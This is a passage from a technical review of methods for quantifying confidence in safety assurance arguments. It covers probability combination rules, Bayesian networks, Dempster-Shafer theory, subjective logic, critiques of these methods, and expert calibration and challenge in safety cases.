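| Sum of doubts | The parent needs every subclaim; any dependence | at least 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | The parent needs every subclaim; they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | The parent needs every subclaim; each builds on those before it | 0.761 |
| Weighted average | Each subclaim covers one of several separate situations | 0.865 |
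| Maximum | Any one subclaim is enough; any dependence | at least 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Any one subclaim is enough; their doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The lowest result leaves a doubt of 0.45, which is 150 times the 0.003 left by the highest. Dependence between the subclaims explains only part of this difference. If the parent needs all three subclaims, its support can't be more probable than the weakest of them, so the answer lies between 0.55 and 0.8 however they depend on one another. A weighted average lies between the weakest and the strongest, here 0.8 and 0.9. If any one subclaim is enough, the answer is at least 0.9. Whatever the three starting numbers are, these ranges meet at their ends but never overlap. The assessor's most important decision is therefore whether the parent needs all the subclaims, any one of them, or whichever one fits the situation. The subclaims'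 independence matters only after that is settled.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby dropped their earlier rules

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed only the product of confidences and the sum of doubts, and applied both to every kind of step. They expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the two results, which are close when doubts are small. With 95% confidence in each of three subclaims and a sideclaim, the product is 81%, while the doubts add up to 20%, which leaves 80% confidence. With 90% confidence in each, the results are 66% and 60%.

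Both rules give low confidence for large arguments. Suppose every step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and the assessor is 99% confident in every item at the bottom. By the product rule, her confidence is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, 53% at the third and about 8% at the fourth. (Bloomfield and Rushby round at each level and get 7%.) The sum of doubts gives zero confidence at the fourth level, because an argument of that height rests on 256 items, and their 1% doubts add up to far more than 100%.

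Both rules also ignore the shape of the argument. The product rule multiplies together the confidence in each piece of evidence, and the result is the same however the steps are arranged. One of the main reasons for wanting a graded measure was to compare arguments, but these rules can't distinguish between arguments that use the same evidence with the same confidence in it. Both rules also lower the calculated confidence when a developer adds supporting evidence. If she backs up her tests with a second, independent analysis, the product rule multiplies her confidence by another number below 1.

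In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use. They kept the product for conditional chains, where it is exact if each number is conditional on the earlier stages. They also kept both rules as warning signals, because one weak subclaim has a large effect on the result.

A rule can be correct and still give a low answer. If the argument for a top claim needs 256 independent items to be true, and each is 99% certain, the chance that all are true is about 8%. To reach 95%, the assessor would need about 99.98% confidence in each. The top claim might be true even if some of the items are false, so 8% is a lower bound on her confidence in it. The old rules gave correct lower bounds for steps that need all their subclaims, but the bounds were often too low to be useful.

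### What happens when a sideclaim fails?

Most steps also have a sideclaim, the condition that must hold for the step to work. For all six rules, Bloomfield and Rushby combine confidence in the subclaims, then multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim. They multiply because the argument needs both the subclaims and the sideclaim, and because knowing whether the sideclaim is true usually doesn't help us judge whether the subclaims are. They also allow multiplying by confidence in the step itself. With confidence of 0.8 in a single subclaim, 0.9 in the sideclaim and 0.95 in the step, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

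Their own example shows the problem with this. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying by 0.9 lowers her confidence to about 89.5%, which is less than either method gives alone.

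Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but here it lowers confidence. Testing alone gave 95%, and adding the static analysis reduced that by more than five percentage points even though the analysis found nothing wrong, so she could raise the figure by deleting the analysis from the case.

The law of total probability shows where the missing confidence went. The parent claim can be true with the sideclaim true or with the sideclaim false, and a full calculation includes both:

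P(parent) = P(sideclaim) × P(parent | sideclaim) + P(not sideclaim) × P(parent | not sideclaim)

If the two methods are not independent, the assessor can use the maximum rule, which does not require independence, and fall back on the 95% confidence from testing. With 90% confidence that the methods are independent, her overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905, or about 99%. Multiplying 0.995 by 0.9 alone leaves out the second term, which treats her as having no evidence from either method if they share a weakness.

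This assumes that discovering a shared weakness would not make her trust the tests less, though it might if, for instance, both methods relied on the same faulty tool. Even with a fallback of 80%, the total would be about 97.5%, still above the figure for testing alone. In the conclusion of the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby include both terms when they calculate risk by the chain of confidence, so the correction fits their approach.

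Bloomfield had used a fallback of this kind two decades earlier, in a paper with Littlewood, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They studied safety cases with two separate arguments, or legs, for the same claim. A leg might rest on statistical testing, under the assumption that the tests resemble real operation. In their main example, each leg gives 90% confidence in the claim if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. They cautiously count the claim as false if a leg's assumption is false, so one leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% confidence.

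When an argument has two legs, each with its own assumption, a false assumption removes only its own leg, and confidence then depends on the other leg. The claim is treated as false only if both assumptions are false.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the figure that independence would give) | 89.1% |

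In this model the second leg never reduces confidence in the claim, though it may not increase it. The figures stay below 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood also assume, again cautiously, that two good legs are no better than one. If two good legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions.

Setting the second term to zero makes more sense for some other sideclaims. If the list of hazards for the protection system is incomplete, the subclaims about the listed hazards provide no evidence about the missing one. The system may cope with it, but the case gives no reason to think so. Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim then gives a sensible lower bound. An assessor using Bloomfield and Rushby's method should therefore ask how much support would remain if each sideclaim were false.

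### How much does independence matter?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the product of doubts is accurate when the lines of evidence are independent, and that it can be further off when confidence in them is low. If two subclaims each have 49% confidence, the product of doubts gives 74%, but the true figure could be anything from 49%, if one line of evidence covers only what the other covers, to 98%, if they don't overlap. With confidences of 95% and 90%, the range is only 95% to 100%.

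That comparison looks different in terms of doubt, which matters more for risk. In the 49% example, the rule gives a doubt of 26% and the worst case is 51%, about twice as much. In the testing example, the rule gives 0.5% and the worst case is 5%, ten times as much. If a wrong claim could mean certain failure, expected risk would also be almost ten times as high. Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous when the evidence on every side is strong.

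Bloomfield and Littlewood thought full independence between the legs unlikely. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real operation, they might conclude that they understood the system less well than they had believed, and would then have reason to doubt the formal specification too, even though it belonged to the other leg. Developers might do better by choosing legs with different weaknesses, but each leg would probably have to rest on weaker assumptions and need more evidence to make up for them. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, later used a Bayesian network to study an idealised case of this kind.

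### Can "and" be read as a union?

Bloomfield and Rushby count the argument about unreachable code as sound only if the subclaims from testing and static analysis are both true. But to calculate confidence in the same step, they apply a rule normally used for "or", a choice they know is unusual and defend with a picture.

A rectangle can represent every way in which the program might have unreachable code. Testing rules out 95% of the area and static analysis rules out 90%. If they are independent, both rule out the same 85.5% of the area, and at least one rules out 95% + 90% − 85.5% = 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this union as their confidence in the parent claim. An ordinary reading of "and" would give the overlap, 85.5%.

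The chance that both lines of reasoning are right is 85.5%, and the chance that at least one is right is 99.5%. The second figure is the confidence in the parent claim only if either line would be enough on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assessor to examine both lines and find both sound, rather than use one because she dislikes the other. This is a reasonable demand to make of a reviewer, but it doesn't change the condition for using the 99.5% figure.

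For unreachable code, that may well be true. If the static analysis is right, there is no unreachable code, whatever the tests showed. It is not true of the two subclaims about coolant loss in the reactor case, because the parent claim needs the written requirements to be right and the system to meet them. If the subclaims are independent and an assessor has 95% confidence in one and 90% in the other, the argument supports 85.5% confidence in the parent. If she multiplied her doubts instead, she would report 99.5% and understate her doubt by a factor of 29. The two steps have the same logical form, so she has to understand the claims to choose the right rule.

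The product of doubts is exact in one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, which combines a statistical leg that gives 81% confidence with a proof that the software has no faults. The proof makes the claim certain if its assumption is true, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, confidence in the claim is 98.1%, which matches the product of doubts (0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019). The product is exact here because a valid proof establishes the claim by itself. For two statistical legs of 81% each, the product of doubts gives 96.4% confidence, compared with 89.1% in their more cautious model.

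Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average for steps that divide a claim by hazard. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone and 10% from other cases, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, respectively. Weighting these by share of risk gives an average of 90.5%, and multiplying by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim reduces it to 89.6%.

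If exactly one of these situations will arise, 90.5% is the right confidence that the system will cope with it. But a claim that the system is safe against *every* hazard needs all three subclaims to be true, and confidence in that can't exceed 80%. If the subclaims are independent, it is 68%, and without that assumption it could be as low as 65%. A reactor protection system may face many kinds of demand over its life, so an assessor checking whether it can handle them all should not average. An average can also hide one very weak subclaim among many strong ones, as Graydon and Holloway showed for several earlier methods.

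Finally, P(C | E) includes whatever confidence the assessor had in the claim before she saw the evidence. The rectangle picture leaves out this prior, because everything in it starts in doubt and each line of evidence gets credit only for the doubt it removes. If P(C | E) is assessed from the same prior for both testing and static analysis, multiplying the doubts left after each counts that prior twice.

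Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose testing by itself would bring the assessor to 95%, and static analysis by itself would bring her to 90%. Suppose also that the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The right combined confidence depends on where she started:

| Confidence before either result | Confidence after both, by Bayes' rule | Product of doubts |
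|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

In the last row, she was 90% confident both before and after the static analysis. The analysis gave her no information, so it scores zero on Good's measure. Her confidence should stay at the 95% that testing gave her, but the product of doubts still reduces her doubt tenfold.

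## Do more elaborate methods of calculating confidence work better?

A Bayesian network avoids counting the prior twice because it has one starting probability for each uncertain quantity and updates them all together when evidence comes in. It can also represent dependence between subclaims, which the elementary rules either ignore or replace with a worst-case assumption. Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic address the criticism that a single probability doesn't show how much the assessor knew when she chose it. For example, she may give a claim a probability of 50% because half of all similar claims turned out to be false, or because she has no idea whether it is true.

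### Bayesian networks

Researchers have tried Bayesian networks on safety problems since the 1990s. For example, *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) continued earlier work on a network for computers in nuclear plants.

Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing network, whose results appeared earlier, is small enough to work through by hand. Developers write the system from a specification. Testers use the same specification to build an oracle, which is whatever they rely on to decide whether a test result is right. The network therefore has arrows from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from the system and the oracle to the test result. The assessor has to supply nine probabilities.

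| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The system is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| The oracle is correct | 95% if the specification is correct, 2% if not |
| A correct system passes its tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| An incorrect system passes its tests | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

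An incorrect system can arise in two ways. The developers may have departed from a correct specification, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Such a system passes with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0625. Alternatively, the specification and the system may both be wrong, with probability 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. The oracle is then almost certainly wrong too, and the system passes with probability 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.295. Averaged over both cases, an incorrect system passes about 14% of the time.

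The network gives exactly the 33% that Bloomfield and Rushby print if the last entry in the table is 86% instead of 30% and it already includes a fifth quantity that they introduce later. They therefore probably used a different table from the one they printed. The error does no harm, because they describe their inputs as "plucked from the air". But it more than doubled the doubt left after a pass, from 0.22% to 0.51%, and it would be much harder to find in a network of forty quantities instead of four.

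The calculation also shows the effect of the arrows. If the oracle were just as reliable on average, at 94%, but independent of the specification, an incorrect system would pass only 6.5% of the time. The shared specification more than doubles that rate, and about 70% of the incorrect systems that pass come from the 1% of cases in which the specification is wrong. An assessor would not have found that weak point using any of the elementary rules.

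After finding it, she can ask what would help. Bloomfield and Rushby add a rating of how testable the specification is, and let testing begin only if the rating is high. With the values in the printed tables, an incorrect system then passes 7.6% of the time, and the doubt after a pass falls to 0.09%. They think this kind of exploration is more useful than the numbers, because it makes people consider how the subclaims depend on one another.

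In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, unless the assessor assumes some simple pattern among them. She also has to draw the arrows herself, because an assurance case shows which claims support which but not whether two subclaims rely on the same specification. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed generating the network automatically from the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the result just copies the shape of the argument and has no arrows between subclaims, so it is as complicated as any other network but lacks the main benefit. They would use the elementary rules by default and draw a network only for steps whose subclaims depend on one another.

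### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright used a similar network to study a two-legged argument for the claim that a protection system's pfd is better than 1 in 1,000. One leg is a run of tests in which an oracle detected no failures. The other is a formal verification, which aims to show that the system meets its specification exactly. They kept the network's 12 inputs as symbols and worked with the formulas to see which beliefs most affect the result.

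In one fairly plausible example, adding the verification leg cuts the doubt left by the tests by two-thirds. With other inputs, adding it increases the doubt, even though the verification succeeded and the tests found no problems.

This happens because Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification, and will pass its tests if the oracle is wrong. Verification against a correct specification is much stricter, and in the simplest version of their model only a perfect system passes. A system can therefore be more likely to pass verification if the specification is wrong than if it is right. When it does pass, the assessor has to doubt the specification more than before, and also the oracle, on which her trust in the tests depends.

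As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities for the system. The specification is correct in 950 of them, and both the specification and the oracle are wrong in the other 50. Suppose also that tests with a correct oracle catch every serious fault but no small ones.

| Possibility | At the start | After clean tests | After verification as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, no faults | 95 | 95 | 95 |
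| Correct specification, a small fault, claim true | 760 | 760 | 0 |
| Correct specification, a serious fault, claim false | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, claim true | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong specification, claim false | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Doubt in the claim** | **12%** | **2.8%** | **17%** |

The tests remove 95 bad possibilities. The verification then removes 760 good ones, because a system with a small fault would satisfy the claim but fail the proof. The remaining possibilities are perfect systems and wrong specifications, and the assessor has more doubt than she had before seeing any evidence.

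Verification would help if the tests had missed some serious faults in systems with correct specifications, since it would catch them. It would also do no harm here if a wrong specification made verification less likely to succeed. If only one in ten of the last 50 possibilities survived verification, the final doubt would be 2.5%. An assessor who sees this effect in her own network should therefore ask whether she really believes that everything passes verification against a wrong specification. That assumption is cautious about one leg, but it has turned out to be far from neutral between the legs.

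Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether a successful extra leg can lower confidence when real experts judge real systems. Even so, their result rules out relying on the product of doubts, which can never lower confidence when a developer adds a leg. An assessor who multiplies doubts will therefore miss any case where the new leg's success should lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright are also sceptical of getting 99% confidence from two legs of 90% simply by multiplying the doubts.

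### Dempster-Shafer theory

In Dempster-Shafer theory, the assessor divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. She can put mass on the set of all answers to express that she doesn't know. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light, where someone might assign 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off".

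Belief in a statement is the total mass on answers that guarantee it, so belief that the light is on is 0.2. Plausibility is 1 minus belief in the opposite, so the plausibility that it is on is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gap of 0.3 is the mass that the observer hasn't committed either way. With three possible answers, mass can also go on a pair of them. For example, someone looking at a distant traffic signal through fog could put mass on "red or yellow" without dividing it between the two colours.

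Dempster's rule combines evidence from two independent sources. Suppose two reviewers judge whether the list of hazards for a reactor protection system is complete. The first assigns a mass of 0.6 to "complete", 0.1 to "incomplete" and 0.3 to "don't know", and the second assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rule multiplies every mass from one reviewer by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two answers have in common.

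| | Second: complete (0.5) | Second: incomplete (0.2) | Second: don't know (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: complete (0.6)** | complete, 0.30 | conflict, 0.12 | complete, 0.18 |
| **First: incomplete (0.1)** | conflict, 0.05 | incomplete, 0.02 | incomplete, 0.03 |
| **First: don't know (0.3)** | complete, 0.15 | incomplete, 0.06 | don't know, 0.09 |

The rule discards the two conflicting products, because the list can't be both complete and incomplete, and divides the other products by their sum, 0.83. That leaves 0.76 on "complete", 0.13 on "incomplete" and 0.11 on "don't know". The belief that the list is complete is therefore 76%, and its plausibility is 87%.

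Discarding the conflict can give strange results. Suppose one reviewer puts 0.9 on "complete", the other puts 0.9 on "incomplete", and each leaves 0.1 on "don't know". The rule discards the conflicting 0.81 and rescales the rest to 0.47 for "complete", 0.47 for "incomplete" and 0.05 for "don't know". The recorded ignorance has halved even though the reviewers contradict each other. Researchers have proposed many other rules that treat conflict differently. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also object that the theory combines three questions they would rather judge separately: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections and how strong it is.

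Guiochet and colleagues avoid conflict by allowing no disbelief. The assessor assigns some belief to a claim and leaves the rest uncommitted. If two independent lines of support give belief of 0.75 and 0.5 in the same claim, and she has no doubt that each would be enough, the combined belief is 0.875. The remaining 0.125 is again the product of the doubts (0.25 × 0.5), relabelled as uncertainty.

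The new label matters less once somebody has to make a decision. The chain-of-confidence formula for risk takes a single value for the probability that the claim is true, and with the first two reviewers that value could be anywhere from 76% to 87%. A cautious regulator would use 76%, so the plausibility would not affect the decision. It could still help earlier, in deciding whether to pay for more evidence. A wide gap between the two figures suggests that more study would help, whereas a narrow gap between two low figures suggests that the system needs changing.

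### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, keeps the separate place for ignorance and ties it to counts of evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate, the probability the assessor would give without any evidence. From r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the opinion is

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

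W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no question, and a larger W makes uncertainty shrink more slowly. To get an ordinary probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, eight successes and no failures give belief of 0.8, uncertainty of 0.2 and a probability of 0.90. A record of 89 successes and nine failures gives the same probability, but with belief of 0.89, disbelief of 0.09 and uncertainty of only 0.02, so a reader who saw only the probability could not tell the two records apart.

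Standard probability theory can also distinguish the two records. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely the assessor thinks each possible success rate is, and the curve for the longer record is much narrower. Subjective logic adds operators for combining opinions without handling the curves directly.

The assessor still has to choose the operator. Suppose two sources each give belief of 0.8 and uncertainty of 0.2 in the same claim.

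| How the assessor combines the two opinions | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging fusion, for sources that depend on each other | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cumulative fusion, for sources with separate evidence | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Dempster's rule, for independent sources | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The methods in the last two rows both assume independent sources, but their uncertainties differ almost threefold. Cumulative fusion treats the opinions as two sets of eight successes and pools them into 16. Dempster's rule calculates the probability that at least one source has settled the matter. Anyone moving from one theory to the other needs to know that "independent sources" leads to different arithmetic in each.

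Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign an operator to every link of an argument. For a link from a premise to a conclusion, the assessor gives her opinion of the premise and two opinions of the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. They treat an assumption attached to a claim the same way.

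If the opinions contain no uncertainty, this method is the law of total probability, so it includes the term that Bloomfield and Rushby drop when they multiply by the sideclaim. In the earlier example of testing and static analysis, it would give the sensible 99% instead of 89.5%. This improves on simple multiplication, but it doubles the number of judgements behind each link, and people find it awkward to judge how likely a conclusion is when its main support has failed. Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with an example assessment, which can show that the calculation works in practice but not that its results are trustworthy.

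A companion paper, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, applies these ideas to a program that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests the program found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas turn these counts into belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001, and the paper attaches this opinion to a claim about the program's performance. (It then adds extra uncertainty, because the test images may not have been good enough.)

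This confuses a probability in a claim with confidence in the claim. The program found about 95.6% of the cones in the test images. If those images represent real roads, a claim that it finds at least 90% of cones is practically certain to be true, and a claim that it finds at least 99% is practically certain to be false. A belief of 0.956 would be wrong for either claim, so an assessor has to state the threshold before turning a success rate into confidence.

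The paper's main proposal is to keep updating confidence after the program goes into use. A monitor compares the proportion of missed cones with a limit. Confidence rises gradually while the program stays within the limit, but a violation immediately moves belief to disbelief. Simply adding to the counts would lower belief far too slowly, since 20 misses in a row would reduce it only from 95.6% to 94.8%.

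The paper calls its rule explicitly non-Bayesian and puts quick reactions ahead of exact probabilities, which is reasonable for an alarm. But after a violation, the number no longer follows from the evidence by the laws of probability, so a regulator can't safely put it into a formula for risk. A Bayesian could also react quickly, by allowing in advance for the possibility that road conditions have changed.

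### Twelve methods and their own examples

Most proposals for calculating confidence come with a worked example in which the answer looks plausible. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for NASA to see whether there was any better evidence for them, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version in *Safety Science*, 2017). Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or one of its relatives, and one takes weighted averages.

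Only two of the 12 methods came with any study of people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the method's answers differed from the students' by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging. But Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, and the students' judgements may have been wrong. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but none had data on its accuracy.

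Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases in which each method gives an implausible answer. Wherever they could, they altered the inventors' own examples, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing the wrong rule or unsuitable weights. They found such cases for nine of the 12 methods. The other three went untested because two of the papers, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example to reproduce, and the example in the third had nothing suitable to alter.

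One group of counterexamples has a weak subclaim among many strong ones. Suppose a case has 20 subclaims, one for each hazard, with 95% confidence in 19 of them and 5% in the last. The average is 90.5%, which looks high, but if the system must cope with every hazard, confidence in the parent claim can't exceed 5%.

In another example, only the way the argument is divided changes. With 95% confidence in one subclaim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. If the author splits the first subclaim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average of the 11 rises to 90.9%, even though nobody has learned anything about the system.

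The third involves a Bayesian network that Zhao and colleagues built from a standard pattern. When confidence that the hazard list is complete is 99.9%, confidence that the system is safe is 89.996%. When Graydon and Holloway reduce confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety falls only to 86.404%. An assessor who is practically certain that the hazard analysis missed something would therefore lose less than four percentage points of confidence in safety.

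The arithmetic in this last case is correct. The results imply that the network gives the system a 90.0% chance of being safe if the list is complete and an 86.4% chance if it is not. The problem is the second figure, which no one would have chosen after thinking about this particular system. The network's structure came from a general pattern, which gave reasonable-looking results for the values its inventors tried.

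Graydon and Holloway leave open the possibility that some methods of calculating confidence could work. A method that sometimes gives absurd answers might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but showing that would take controlled experiments or studies of past systems. They conclude that until someone has done that work, nobody should recommend these methods as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

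### Does rejecting unsound arguments first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples don't apply to their method. They admit that their elementary rules are also fairly insensitive to one weak subclaim among many. But they calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and nobody would judge a subclaim true with 5% confidence in it, or accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence in it. The assessors would stop and repair the case before averaging anything.

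This is a good answer for the extreme examples, because a calculation that gives bad results only for arguments everyone has already rejected is not very dangerous.

They also have a numerical answer for the hazard list. They multiply 90% confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the list, which gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9% and 76.5% when it is 85%. If somebody insisted on using 0.01%, the result would be 0.009%. The result falls as confidence in the hazard list falls, as it should.

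Their answer to the splitting example is weaker. They call it contrived and argue that if a developer divides one test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true when the ten parts are evidence for the same claim, but not when they are subclaims about different hazards. If an assessor is 95% confident that the system copes with all ten kinds of coolant loss, she must be at least 95% confident that it copes with each.

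Their own weighted average is a better defence. If coolant loss accounts for half the risk, its ten new subclaims must together get half the weight, and the average stays at 72.5% however many subclaims the author splits it into. The inflated figure comes from giving all 11 subclaims equal weight.

Rejecting unsound arguments also requires a decision about each subclaim. That decision depends on a threshold of confidence, as does the verdict that a case is indefeasible, but Bloomfield and Rushby don't give one. They treat the hazard list as acceptable in their calculation with 85% confidence in it. They also illustrate their rule for conditional chains with the AI example in which confidence in detecting attacks is 48%, though few people would assert as true something they thought slightly more likely to be false.

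Suppose the assessors do set a threshold, and accept a subclaim only if they are at least 95% confident in it. If a parent claim needs 20 independent subclaims that each just pass, confidence in it is only 36%, even though the subclaims average 95%. If the assessors know nothing about how the subclaims depend on one another, confidence in the parent could be zero. To guarantee 95% for the parent however the subclaims depend on one another, they would have to demand 99.75% for each of the 20, or 97.5% if there were only two. The right threshold therefore depends on how many subclaims there are and how they combine, which the calculation was supposed to work out after the screening.

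Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge part of this, and want the probabilities to show any subclaim that evaluators accept with less certainty than the others. The separate figures can do that if someone reads them before they are combined into an average, which can hide a low figure.

Rushby's research institute, SRI, has described the purpose of the numbers in a similar way. According to its *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides about an earlier version of the method, assessors don't use probabilistic doubt for overall decisions. A program colours the parts of the argument by how doubtful they are, so that assessors can keep track of the weak ones and compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance. Graydon and Holloway criticised calculations that help decide whether a system may enter service, and their criticism applies much less to a coloured diagram. It still applies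 to the comparisons, because an author who splits a strong subclaim into ten can make a case look better than its rival without improving the evidence.

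## How good are the human judgements behind the numbers?

Every colour in such a diagram comes from a probability that somebody chose. If an assessor is 90% confident in a hazard list when she should be 70% confident, no rule for combining probabilities will correct the error. According to *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, structured arguments are meant to make expert judgement explicit and to shift our dependence on it towards questions where we can trust it. Whether we can trust experts on a question depends largely on whether they ever find out that they were wrong about questions of that kind.

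### Calibration and feedback

An assessor is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims to which she gives a 90% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for her other probabilities. Weather forecasters are the usual example. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 30% of those days. They forecast often and soon learn whether it rained. People, including experts, tend to be overconfident when they answer hard questions without that kind of feedback.

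Assessors of critical software rarely get such feedback. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a reactor protection system has a pfd below 1 in 10,000, and the system then faces 40 demands in its working life. If the true pfd is 1 in 1,000, ten times that limit, the system still has a 96% chance of never failing, and the assessor would probably go on thinking she had been right.

Even when answers come promptly, it takes a long time to check whether someone's 99% confidence is justified. An assessor who says "99%" but is right only 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 such judgements right in a row. That chance falls below 1% only after about 90 judgements, and few assessors make that many about claims that are later settled. The error matters because her doubt should be 5%, five times what she stated. For a claimed pfd of 1 in 10,000, assuming the worst case in which the system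 always fails if the claim is wrong, 5% doubt means 501 expected failures in 10,000 demands, rather than the 101 expected with 1% doubt.

A useful assessor must be calibrated and must also give different probabilities to good and bad systems. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

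Experiments on safety judgements are scarce, and the ones described earlier measured agreement more than accuracy. The 12 experts whom Bloomfield and colleagues consulted disagreed, which is a reason not to rely on one expert but doesn't show who was closer to the truth. When Cyra and Górski's students judged the same step twice, their answers varied too much to distinguish 95% from 99% reliably, though working assessors may be more consistent. A more direct test of accuracy would be to ask reviewers how likely a program is to contain a certain kind of fault, and then look for the fault.

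### What structured elicitation can repair

Elicitation means getting probabilities from experts. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, experts first give their estimates separately. An organiser then sends them a summary of everyone's answers, usually with reasons, and they revise their own over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior engineer can more easily disagree with the head of the department.

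An organiser can also score the experts. In Roger Cooke's method, the experts answer some questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. Those whose answers are well calibrated and reasonably precise then get more weight on the questions that matter.

These procedures can improve expert judgements considerably. Writing a question precisely enough for several people to answer it often reveals that they had understood the claim differently. Having experts answer separately stops the group from settling on the first number someone says. Scoring can expose an expert who is wildly overconfident, and it gives her some of the feedback her job doesn't.

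No procedure can supply knowledge that the whole panel lacks. If none of the experts has thought of a blocked cooling-water intake, several rounds of Delphi may only make them agree more closely on a hazard list that omits it. Scored questions have a different weakness because they must resemble the real question. An organiser could ask how many faults testers found in last year's software, but she can't ask for the true pfd of ten similar protection systems, because nobody knows it. An expert who does well on the questions about faults may not be good at judging very small probabilities of failure.

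The organiser also has to decide what to do with any disagreement that remains. Suppose nine experts put the pfd of a safety function at 1 in 100 and three put it at 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 100, but the mean is about 1 in 31, and more than three quarters of it comes from the three pessimists. It would be better to ask what the three are worried about before choosing between those figures, because they may have noticed a defeater that the others missed.

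### Developers and challengers

Elicitation also can't stop people from wanting a particular answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, warns that developers who write their own safety case may try to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. They may then show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. For example, developers who expect an AI model to be bad at hacking might test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out its abilities.

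The developer needs to find one argument that works, while the evaluator looks for any place where it fails. Barrett and colleagues propose organising the search for failures in stages. The team first attacks its own case, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking what the most likely reason would be. People elsewhere in the company then look for defeaters, followed by outsiders. The team repairs the case after each stage.

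They compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased but their biases largely cancel out. It would be a mistake to expect biases in probabilities to cancel out too, since nothing makes them equal in size.

The developer may have had two years and full access to the system, while an outside challenger gets two weeks and a document. A court also has a neutral judge or jury.

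Challenge works better for finding specific defects. If a challenger discovers that the tests included too few slow coolant leaks, anyone can check this, whatever her motives. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in that work said the reviewers found it partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

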